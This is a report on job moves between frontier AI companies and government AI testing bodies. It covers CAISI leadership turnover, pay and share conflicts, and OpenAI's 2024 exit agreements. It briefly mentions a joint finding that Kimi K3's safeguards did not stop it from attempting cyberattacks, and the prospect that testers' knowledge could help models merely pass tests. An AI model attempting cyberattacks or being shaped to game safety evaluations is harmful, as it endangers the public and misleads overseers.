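# Career moves between government, universities, think tanks and frontier AI companies

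## The institutions, the kinds of move and the questions they raise

People who work on artificial intelligence policy move between four kinds of employer: governments, universities, think tanks and frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A researcher may leave one of these companies to test its models for a government, and an official may leave government to advise the company. Movement between public office and the organisations its decisions affect is called the revolving door. *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* (2019), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, gives two reasons why employers want people who make such moves: they know how policy is made, and they know their former colleagues. Some observers think government and business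 both benefit, while others see an unfair advantage in dealings with the state and an opening for conflicts of interest.

The pool of people in AI is small. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a study of how the leading models came about, maps the ties between roughly 60 named leaders and 40 organisations. OpenAI is at the centre, with more moves both to and from it than any other organisation. The map was designed to cover prominent people, and its links include investments and research collaborations as well as jobs, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary staff or civil servants move. But it helps explain why the same people keep appearing as representatives of different institutions.

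### Four settings

Governments make the binding decisions. They pass laws, control exports and buy AI systems, and since 2023 some have also run specialist bodies to test the most advanced models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, tests advanced models for national security risks and is industry's main point of contact in government. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before and after release and advises ministers on the risks.

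The American body has been renamed and the British one has moved department. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recast it as "pro-innovation" (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). By October 2026 it had another official name, shown on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. UK AISI moved in July 2026 from the science department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) points out that neither body started with regulatory powers. Each needs companies to give it access, which CAISI gets through voluntary agreements, including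 those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Universities train the researchers whom the other institutions hire, and employ professors who study AI systems and advise on them. Some government officials also come directly from universities. For example, Arvind Raman, the NIST director who has also been CAISI's acting head, was dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026).

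Think tanks turn research into proposals that a legislator or minister can use. Their people often have several affiliations. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Ball (2025) thanked three "institutional homes": the Mercatus Center, Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI risks that its authors consider neglected, lists both think tanks and universities among the groups that try to shape AI policy in line with their own interests or concerns, so it would be a mistake to treat either as neutral between state and industry.

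Frontier AI companies build the models, decide when to release them and know more about them than anyone outside. They also lobby and employ policy staff. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

### Five kinds of move

Moves between these settings fall into five groups.

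- Company to government. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of UK AISI, whose AI Security Institute profile lists several other leaders with company backgrounds. Collin Burns, a company researcher, headed CAISI for less than a week, as 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026) recalled.
- Government to company. Dean Ball, who helped write federal AI policy, joined OpenAI in June 2026, as The Next Web (2026) reported.
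- Two posts at once. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would combine two British government roles with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.
- Temporary placement, which covers fellowships, secondments (an employer lends out a member of staff) and academic leave. Yarin Gal, a professor, spent a period as research director of UK AISI and now appears among its former leaders on the AI Security Institute careers page.
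- Company to university or nonprofit. Leung's Stanford fellowship comes close, though years of government work lie between it and OpenAI.

Leung fits three of the five, and such overlap is typical. Chris Liddell, who joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, had been a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House and before that an executive at Microsoft and General Motors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). Paul Christiano, who once led AI safety testing for the US government, became a director of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). His new role doesn't fit neatly as either a company job or a nonprofit one.

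It is still useful to separate the groups because the private interest arises at a different time in each. An official who may one day work for a company can only guess which company it will be. Someone on secondment knows from the first day that they will return to the employer that sent them. Someone with two posts has both interests at the same time, so a waiting period after leaving office cannot address the conflict.

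No comparable count of such moves exists for AI policy. The nearest American figures come from the Congressional Research Service, which worked with students at Texas A&M University to trace 6,665 political appointees from the George W. Bush and Obama administrations. About 8 per cent had registered as lobbyists before or after their government service. The Department of Commerce, where CAISI now sits, had the highest share at 18 per cent, and the Department of Justice the lowest at 1 per cent. These figures predate CAISI and leave out career staff. They also don't count people who joined a company without registering to lobby, such as a former official who went to run its safety tests or sit on its board.

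### Independence, expertise and incentives

People are independent when their personal gain or loss doesn't depend on which judgement they reach and state. A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could influence how someone carries out a public duty, whether or not it does. An official who owns shares in a company and also tests its models therefore has a conflict even if every test is scrupulous, and pointing this out doesn't accuse the official of wrongdoing.

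Regulatory capture is a much stronger claim. It means that public decisions have come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. *Brainrot* uses the term in nearly this sense, but includes capture by other special interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a wider definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in which capture is the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form. This would include a company winning a policy argument with good evidence. A list of job moves cannot establish capture in the narrower sense, because that requires showing that the public lost out.

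The narrower test is hard to apply to CAISI. The duties NIST has published for it include helping industry develop voluntary standards and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A CAISI official who sides with a company on such a question may simply be doing the job as the administration openly defined it.

Governments can threaten independence too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early warning system for AI risks, describes an inverse of capture, in which a government with power over AI companies uses it to punish those that fall out of political favour. This worry has become practical in Washington. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White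 House. A month later two former officials said, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics, or deference to the industry, might influence the centre's findings. Others thought the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that the president would ensure continued US leadership in AI. Officials in this position may lose some independence without changing careers.

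The need for expertise can conflict with the need for independence. *Law Proofing the Future* names three features that make AI prone to capture: fast innovation, concentrated resources, and the gap between what companies know and what regulators know. That knowledge gap is also the best reason to hire from companies. A testing body staffed only by people without industry ties would be independent, but it might have to take a developer's word for what its model can do. Araujo and colleagues reported the same tension in the early institutes, noting that critics described the institutes' relationship with industry as productive but a possible threat to their impartiality.

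Suppose a safety researcher leaves a frontier AI company for a government testing body and keeps some shares. The body gains expertise but loses some independence, because a damning test result could now cost one of its staff money. Selling the shares would remove that conflict, but the researcher would still have an incentive to stay on good terms with a possible future employer. If the researcher later returns to the company, the government loses the expertise and the company gains someone who knows how the tests work. That knowledge might help the company build safer models, or it might only help its models pass the tests.

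Tighter rules do not avoid this problem. A Senate committee warned in 1977, in a passage that the Congressional Research Service reproduces, that overly strict limits would make it harder for the government to attract and keep able people. The prospect of well-paid private work later may even draw better candidates to public jobs. Whether a given move was good for policy therefore depends on which of the three someone cares about most, and for which institution.

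### Four ways a move could matter

The most obvious suspicion is that officials do favours for a future employer. If they do, we would expect officials who later join a company to have treated it more gently than its competitors while still in government. General friendliness to industry would be weaker evidence, because a minister's policy could produce it even in officials who never intend to leave. The Congressional Research Service cites two studies which concluded that the prospect of private jobs had led regulators to support the industry they oversaw.

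The prospect of a company job can also make officials stricter. A company struggling with complicated rules will pay for somebody who has mastered them, so an ambitious official has a reason to build skill by taking hard cases and writing demanding tests, and to earn a reputation for rigour. If so, officials who later leave should do more exacting work than colleagues who stay, including on their future employers, and the difference should grow when companies are hiring. The public does not necessarily benefit, because needlessly complex rules also raise the pay of people who understand them. The Congressional Research Service points to two studies that found regulators may act more aggressively "regardless of their future job prospects". This counts against the idea that officials generally become lenient, but it is not much evidence that hopes of a job made them strict.

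Contacts matter mostly after the move. A former official may be able to get a meeting or an early hint that a stranger could not. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the former official's access or fees drop when a former colleague leaves office. If they drop while the official's knowledge stays the same, the official was relying on contacts. One study in the Congressional Research Service review attributed a good part of lobbying income to whom lobbyists know rather than what they know about the subject. Another traced most of the revenue of private lobbying firms to employees with government experience, but former officials bring both contacts and knowledge, so that figure alone cannot separate the two.

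The remaining way is for people to absorb an outlook from their colleagues, which requires no reward. The outlook includes views about which risks are serious, whose evidence counts and what sort of rule is obviously unworkable. People can carry it from a company into government, or acquire it after moving from government to a company. Evidence for this would be views that shift after someone arrives, shift further the longer they stay, and hold even on questions where they have no money or future job at stake. The Congressional Research Service notes that past researchers have argued that officials with industry experience are more supportive of regulated industry than officials without it. That pattern is consistent with an absorbed outlook, but another explanation fits it equally well.

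### The selection effect

A selection effect is a difference that comes from who chooses to move, not from what the move does to them. If an adviser who favours light regulation joins an AI company and still favours it afterwards, the job has not changed the adviser's mind. Ball argued against a central government regulator for frontier AI in April 2025, more than a year before joining OpenAI, so that view cannot have come from the job.

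The effect can look large in a group. Suppose ten policy advisers are evenly split between favouring light rules and strict ones, and a company hires three who favour light rules. A later survey would find that all three company employees favour light rules, compared with two of the seven advisers who stayed outside, even though nobody had changed their mind. The company may not even have screened for opinions, since people tend to apply to places whose work they approve of.

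What a person wrote before a move is therefore among the more useful evidence in any particular case, though it has limits. A new job can change which subjects people write about, or how forcefully, without changing their opinions. People could also, in principle, adjust their views years earlier in the hope of an offer. To separate these possibilities properly, a researcher would want to track people before and after they move, along with similar people who tried to move and could not, or find a rule that barred some officials from moving but not others.

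## Company researchers who enter government

Staff at a frontier AI company know what went into a model's training, which dangerous requests it answered in internal tests, and how its behaviour changed between versions. A government that wants to check the company's safety claims can either ask for this information and trust the answers or test the model itself.

Testing a model takes skill because a failed attempt is ambiguous. If an official asks a model to break into a practice computer network and it fails, the model may be incapable of it, or the official may have given it poor instructions, the wrong software or too little time. In the second case, a patient criminal could still succeed. People who have built such models have seen how much these choices affect results, so they can better tell a real limit from a bad test. Testers also have few established methods to follow. According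 to NIST (2026), the work of CAISI's Frontier Assessment team includes designing ways to measure partial progress on hard tasks that AI agents attempt.

Most people with experience training frontier models got it at a company, since few universities or public laboratories can afford to train one. A testing body that wants to hire such people has to recruit current or former employees of the firms whose models it will test. Both the American and British institutes did so.

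### How the two institutes recruited

The US institute started small, with around a dozen staff and $10 million in funding in October 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, as Insurance Journal reported when she left in February 2025. Its most prominent recruit from a company was Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still listed Christiano as head of AI safety in the summer of 2026, shortly before he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Transformer also reported that the centre was widely seen as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

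The British institute had more money from the beginning. Araujo and colleagues reported that it had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, at a time when the American body had very few staff. By mid-2026 it had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from a $10 million government technology loan, spread over two years, which Transformer counted and the Associated Press did not.

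Britain has drawn on both company and government experience. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and the interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency.

CAISI has used a federal power called direct-hire authority to recruit technical staff. NIST advertised a post on the Frontier Assessment team under this power, which it said applies to occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates". It used the same wording to advertise for specialists to test models' hacking abilities. The power lets managers bypass laws that give preference to some applicants, such as veterans and former federal employees, so they can make an offer sooner to a suitable engineer at an AI company. At NIST, it covers senior scientific and engineering jobs in pay bands III to V, ExecutiveGov reported. NIST's *Express Interest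 in Working With CAISI* lists other ways for experts to join, including guest researcher arrangements.

### Pay and job security

Direct hire lets an agency make an offer faster, but it does not raise the salary. Federal pay rules keep most government scientists below roughly $200,000 a year. Frontier companies advertise higher salaries for experienced researchers and also offer shares. CAISI could not match that pay even if the rules allowed it, because paying ten researchers $1 million each would use its entire annual appropriation.

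The pay gap affects which researchers enter government as well as how many. Those who accept a large pay cut may care unusually strongly about public work. They may also be able to afford it, in AI often because their company shares have already made them wealthy. Low public pay could therefore bring in more officials with financial conflicts of interest to resolve.

Public employers usually make up for lower pay with job security, but the US institute could not promise that either. Fortune (2025) reported that most of its staff were still on probation in February 2025, a period that typically covers the first year of a federal job. Probationary staff are the easiest to dismiss, and the administration planned to remove 497 of them across NIST, according to Lawfare. The agency went on to lose more than 700 positions in about a year, many through resignations, according to a NIST official quoted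 by CyberScoop. These totals cover all of NIST, so they don't show how many AI testers left, but an engineer considering a move from a company would have had to weigh the risk of losing the new job as well as the lower salary.

By the end of September 2026, neither the Frontier Assessment team nor the team that manages CAISI's agreements with companies was hiring, so a lack of willing candidates was no longer the immediate obstacle for those two teams.

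Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill, would authorise $100 million for it. Another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise its funding to $20 million and write its duties into law, which might help it attract talent, according to Transformer. Having its duties in law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't protect any particular person's job, and the events of April 2026 showed how insecure the top post could be.

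### The Collin Burns case

Collin Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic when the Commerce Department chose him to lead CAISI. The timing was awkward for someone from Anthropic because the company had declined a Pentagon request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". The government was divided on this, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model at the time.

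Within days Burns was out, and two accounts of how it happened appeared almost at once.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gave the first account on 23 April in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell's sources said the Commerce Department picked another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still in onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised the "scientific leadership" that Fall would bring. Neither gave a reason for dropping Burns.

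The Washington Post reported the next day that the White House had pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Transformer later gave a similar account, but wrote that people attributed the removal "in part" to the administration's antipathy toward the company. In November, the Associated Press also described the government hiring a director and firing him within days.

Both accounts could describe the same week, since someone four days into a federal job is usually still onboarding. An earlier version of Mitchell's story said that Burns would leave CAISI, which implies that he had already joined. The accounts disagree more clearly on who made the decision and why. Mitchell's sources described a choice by the Commerce Department, while the Post and Transformer described an intervention by the White House.

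White House officials may have gained a say in running CAISI at around the time Burns lost the job. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would be around April. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

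The department must have known where Burns had worked when it selected him, so his employment history cannot by itself explain the reversal. Something else changed in those few days. Somebody more senior may have objected to that history, which would fit the Post's account and the quarrel with Anthropic, or the department may simply have come to prefer Fall, which would fit its statement. The reporting better supports the first explanation, but it relies largely on unnamed sources, and no official has publicly confirmed the motive.

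Owning shares in Anthropic would have been the most obvious ground for a conflict-of-interest objection. Mitchell and Transformer don't mention whether Burns owned any, or had sold or given them up, and neither does the department's statement. If he did own some, he could have taken the usual steps of selling them or staying out of decisions about Anthropic.

### One company or all of them

People might object to Burns for either of two reasons, which lead to very different policies. Someone who thinks company ties compromise a tester should object equally to a director from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and should be at least partly satisfied if the director sells any shares and stays out of decisions about the former employer. Someone hostile to Anthropic would object only to people from Anthropic, whatever those people did about their finances.

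The administration's other appointments make it unlikely that it objected to hiring from AI companies in general. Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, remained head of AI safety at CAISI for months after Burns had gone. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, whom Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described as Silicon Valley figures, had been the main architects of AI policy in the White House. The comparison with Christiano is imperfect, because a director represents the centre in public and a head of AI safety mostly doesn't. Officials might therefore accept company ties in a head of AI safety that they would reject in a director. Even so, nobody in the administration publicly stated a rule against hiring from AI companies.

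On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about Burns's removal (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna called Burns a "respected AI researcher" and wrote that many people believed hostility toward Burns's former employer had driven the removal. He asked for the specific justification by 1 September. He did not suggest that time at Anthropic or OpenAI should disqualify someone from running CAISI.

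The letter shows what Khanna objected to, but it is weak evidence of what happened in April. It cites only two news stories for the claim about motive, one of them the Post's, so it doesn't independently confirm it. Khanna is also an opposition politician with an interest in embarrassing the administration. But the centre's experts had support in the president's own party too. In June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) treats the staff's closeness to the industry as an asset, praising them as a trusted resource for leading AI companies.

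### CAISI's leadership after Burns

Fall had made his career in government science. Before CAISI, he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, worked on defence programmes in the White House science office and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. His background gave less reason than Burns's to worry about company ties.

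The centre lacked independence during his tenure. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and did not explain why. In June administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while they implemented a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

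That same month the government used export controls to force Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline. CAISI appears to have tested the technology only days before, and Fall held technical meetings with the company and with administration officials. Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a contest among people the president listens to.

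Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. Axios' *Scoop* quoted a Commerce official saying the appointment was always going to be temporary. The department had not indicated this in April, when it announced Fall as "the next Director" without calling him acting or interim. The department gave Johnson no further details about the departure. Khanna's letter first says that Fall resigned, but later refers to public reporting that the White House had ousted both him and Burns.

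Arvind Raman, the former Purdue dean who had become NIST director three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, but it had not done so by early November, when the Associated Press story appeared. By then the administration was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that the plan was a response to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

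Within four months, the post had passed from a company researcher to a government scientist and then to a university engineer. The change in directors' backgrounds did not give the centre more freedom to publish or more influence over decisions. Its dependence on the White House mattered more than where its director had worked.

### Whether company recruits improved the tests

UK AISI has the stronger public record of finding flaws. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 lists multiple vulnerabilities that the institute found, and so does Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. Neither lists any found by CAISI. Since companies decide what goes into these documents, CAISI may have reported problems that they left out or fixed quietly. But the developers acknowledged the flaws UK AISI found, which is better evidence of competent testing than a government's praise for its own staff.

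CAISI's best-known public evaluations concern Chinese models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, reporting security weaknesses, and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The June pause on publication was evidently only partial, because in July CAISI and UK AISI released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

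It is much harder to say how much of this is due to people from companies. Both institutes employ them, so comparing the two cannot isolate their effect, and the British body's far larger staff and budget could explain its longer list of findings. Nobody appears to have published a fair comparison, in which teams with and without company experience test similar models with the same access and time. For now, the claim that former company staff improve public testing depends mostly on the argument above about skill. The UK's results suggest that a body which includes them can do good work.

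There is just as little evidence of deference. If company recruits went easy on their old employers, we might expect UK AISI, whose chief technology officer came from OpenAI, to find flaws in Anthropic's models but few in OpenAI's. In their documents, the companies credit it with finding several in both. The lists include no flaws found by CAISI, where Christiano had come from OpenAI, in either company's models, so they don't suggest that it favoured one over the other. These tests are weak because a tester could also go easy on a former employer by describing a flaw more mildly, which a public list wouldn't reveal.

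The administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to examine Chinese models, and the order to stop publishing came from the staff's superiors. CAISI's focus on Chinese models could look like deference to American companies in general, but these facts explain the pattern without assuming anything about staff loyalties.

Both institutes rely on companies for access to their models, so a director who publishes a harsh report risks being denied the next one, whether that director came from Anthropic, a naval laboratory or a university. NIST describes CAISI's cyber testers as "working closely with AI developers", which the job requires. Barring company recruits would not remove this pressure to be cautious.

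### Could academics and government laboratories do the work?

The strongest argument for hiring from companies is that banning such recruits would make government more dependent on the industry. With fewer staff able to check companies' claims, government would have to rely more on the companies' own conclusions. In the dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026, Amazon raised concerns about their safety and dealt with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who, as Axios noted, does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon may have been entirely right, but an official with no independent means of checking would have had to take either its word or Anthropic's.

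Critics of this view can reply that companies are not the only source of skill. Some dangerous abilities are better understood elsewhere. Intelligence agencies know a great deal about hacking, and public laboratories know about nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. Budd's letter supports CAISI but also praises the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise", and the June executive order gave the NSA a central part in classified tests of what models can do in cyberspace. The Energy Department has supercomputing agreements with AI companies. Some of UK AISI's leaders have come from GCHQ and universities.

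This reply works well for half of the task. A virologist can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a virus, perhaps better than an OpenAI engineer could. The other half is getting the model to show everything it can do, and experience of building models helps with that. Academics can learn to do this, particularly if companies give them deep access, but many academics with such access also have ties to the companies. Intelligence staff have fewer such ties, but their findings tend to remain classified, so the public and outside researchers cannot check them.

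Knowledge gained at a company goes out of date. An engineer who left a frontier company two years ago has never worked on the methods behind its current models. A government that relies on such people has to keep hiring new ones, and some will want to return to industry once their skills start to become outdated. If the argument from scarce expertise is right, it supports continual movement in both directions, which is harder to reconcile with independence from industry than a single hire who stays.

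The strength of the argument also depends on the job. It applies most clearly to people who design and run tests, whose work colleagues from other backgrounds can check. It is weaker for a director, who negotiates with companies and influences what the public learns about them. Company ties damage trust most in that role, and hands-on experience of training models is less essential to it. Supporters of an appointment like Burns's can reasonably answer that a director without technical depth would struggle to recognise a weak test or persuade good researchers to take a pay cut. But a strong technical deputy would address that concern, and CAISI under Fall had one in Christiano.

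## Shares and agreements that outlast a company job

When a researcher who owns company shares moves into public or independent work, the usual remedy for the conflict of interest is to sell the shares. Former employees of frontier AI companies often can't sell when they want to. Many also remain bound by agreements that limit what they may reveal, and until 2024 some had signed away the right to criticise their old employer.

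### How pay in shares works

A company grants shares to an employee, often on joining, and the shares vest, or become the employee's to keep, after the employee has stayed for a set time. Someone who leaves early loses whatever has not yet vested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 over the dangers of AI, left after four months, and the first shares vest after six, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He left with no Anthropic shares but kept some from an earlier job at OpenAI.

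Vested shares can still be hard to sell. Employees of a listed company such as Google can sell theirs on the stock market, but staff at a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or an investor offers to buy shares at a fixed price. The company decides who may take part. Fortune (2024) reported that when SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock in late 2024, sellers needed stock units issued more than two years earlier and could sell at most $10 million each. If too many people wanted to sell, current employees had priority over former ones. In 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

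A stock market listing eventually makes shares easier to sell, but insiders usually agree not to sell during a lock-up period, often about six months after the listing. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees together reportedly held $232 billion in shares (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though early employees presumably have far more than recent ones. Two days after the listing, insiders still had billions of shares locked up, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

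People who leave a company may still have to wait to sell their shares. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company had listed and a lock-up had passed. "So I'm just stuck," he told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*.

### What a policy could cost a former employee

As a hypothetical example, suppose a former employee, now at a think tank, owns $2 million of shares in an AI company, and a proposed safety rule would lower the company's value by 5 per cent. If the rule passes, the shares lose $100,000, which could be most of a year's salary. The same person could also have a financial interest in a rule passing. If a rule hurt the company's rivals more, and so raised the company's value by 3 per cent, the shares would gain $60,000.

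But one adviser rarely decides whether a rule passes. If our former employee's support would raise its chances from 40 to 41 per cent, that support would cost them an expected $1,000. An official who could adopt or reject the rule alone would lose the full $100,000 by adopting it. The same shares therefore give an official a much stronger incentive to oppose the rule than they give a commentator, and the US criminal conflict-of-interest law applies only to the official.

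Ordinary market movements can be larger than either figure. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 two days later, a fall of 21 per cent. A holding worth $2 million at the opening price would have lost more than $400,000 without any change in policy. A former employee with locked-up shares may worry much more about the market than about regulation, which would give them a reason not to add to the bad news.

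The day after leaving, Ho wrote publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and urged former colleagues to sell their shares when they could. This was against his interest as a shareholder, but he was also starting a business to sell training data to those companies. His argument that their models were still poor at work requiring judgement was also an argument for buying his data.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

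A confidentiality agreement forbids sharing non-public information, such as an unreleased test result, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and uses only public facts. A former employee bound only by confidentiality can call a company's published safety plan inadequate, but can't quote the internal memo that led them to think so. A non-disparagement agreement would forbid both.

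Companies have good reasons to require confidentiality. They need to protect trade secrets, and some of what their safety staff know, such as how to get past a model's safeguards, could help criminals. Non-disparagement agreements are harder to justify on safety grounds. Employers elsewhere often pay severance in exchange for them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), which revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested shares. In exchange, OpenAI offered only the chance to keep pay that employees thought they had already earned. An employment lawyer later told Vox that threatening to take back vested shares was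 "egregious and unusual".

The company also pressed departing staff to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to get legal advice, a company representative insisted on the deadline. The representative told another employee who wanted more time that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. One who refused and consulted a lawyer was then warned that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own his shares but might be unable to sell them for years.

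Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, also refused. He had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability, and he wanted to stay free to criticise it. The shares he risked losing were worth about $2 million, according to Time, and Kokotajlo estimated that they made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Piper's first article said he had lost them, but he confirmed later that May that he still had them, according to the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

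OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after the first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Vox then published company documents that complicated this account. A separation letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose their shares. Papers that Altman had signed in April 2023 allowed the company to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero and to choose who could sell in tender offers.

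Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the documents suggested Altman knew about the clauses. His signature shows that he approved the papers, but he may not have read or remembered every clause. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was responsible for it lasting so long.

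On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to a memo seen by CNBC (2024). It also removed non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing non-disparagement promises, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed that most former employees were now free to criticise the company, though they were still bound by confidentiality.

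There is no public evidence that OpenAI ever carried out its threat to cancel shares. Most people signed, so it didn't need to. The reversal protected former employees' ownership of their shares more fully than their ability to sell them. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. But OpenAI had not promised that critics would always be allowed to sell.

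### The right-to-warn letter

Twelve days after OpenAI's memo, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo signed by name. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' risks but have only weak duties to tell governments. Without effective oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower law doesn't solve this because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

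The letter called for four commitments from the companies:

- They would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested financial benefits. Shutting a critic out of a tender offer would break this promise.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body.
- Staff could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
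- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, since an employee would have to judge whether the other routes had failed. A mistaken employee could irreversibly publish dangerous or valuable details. The signatories accepted that staff should first use a good anonymous channel once one existed, but they wanted people to be free to go public until then. In effect, companies would have to build that channel to reduce the risk of a mistaken leak.

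The signatories offered few details of wrongdoing. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges felt thin. The letter would also have looked much the same if its signatories had known of nothing worse. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record.

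### Protection in 2026

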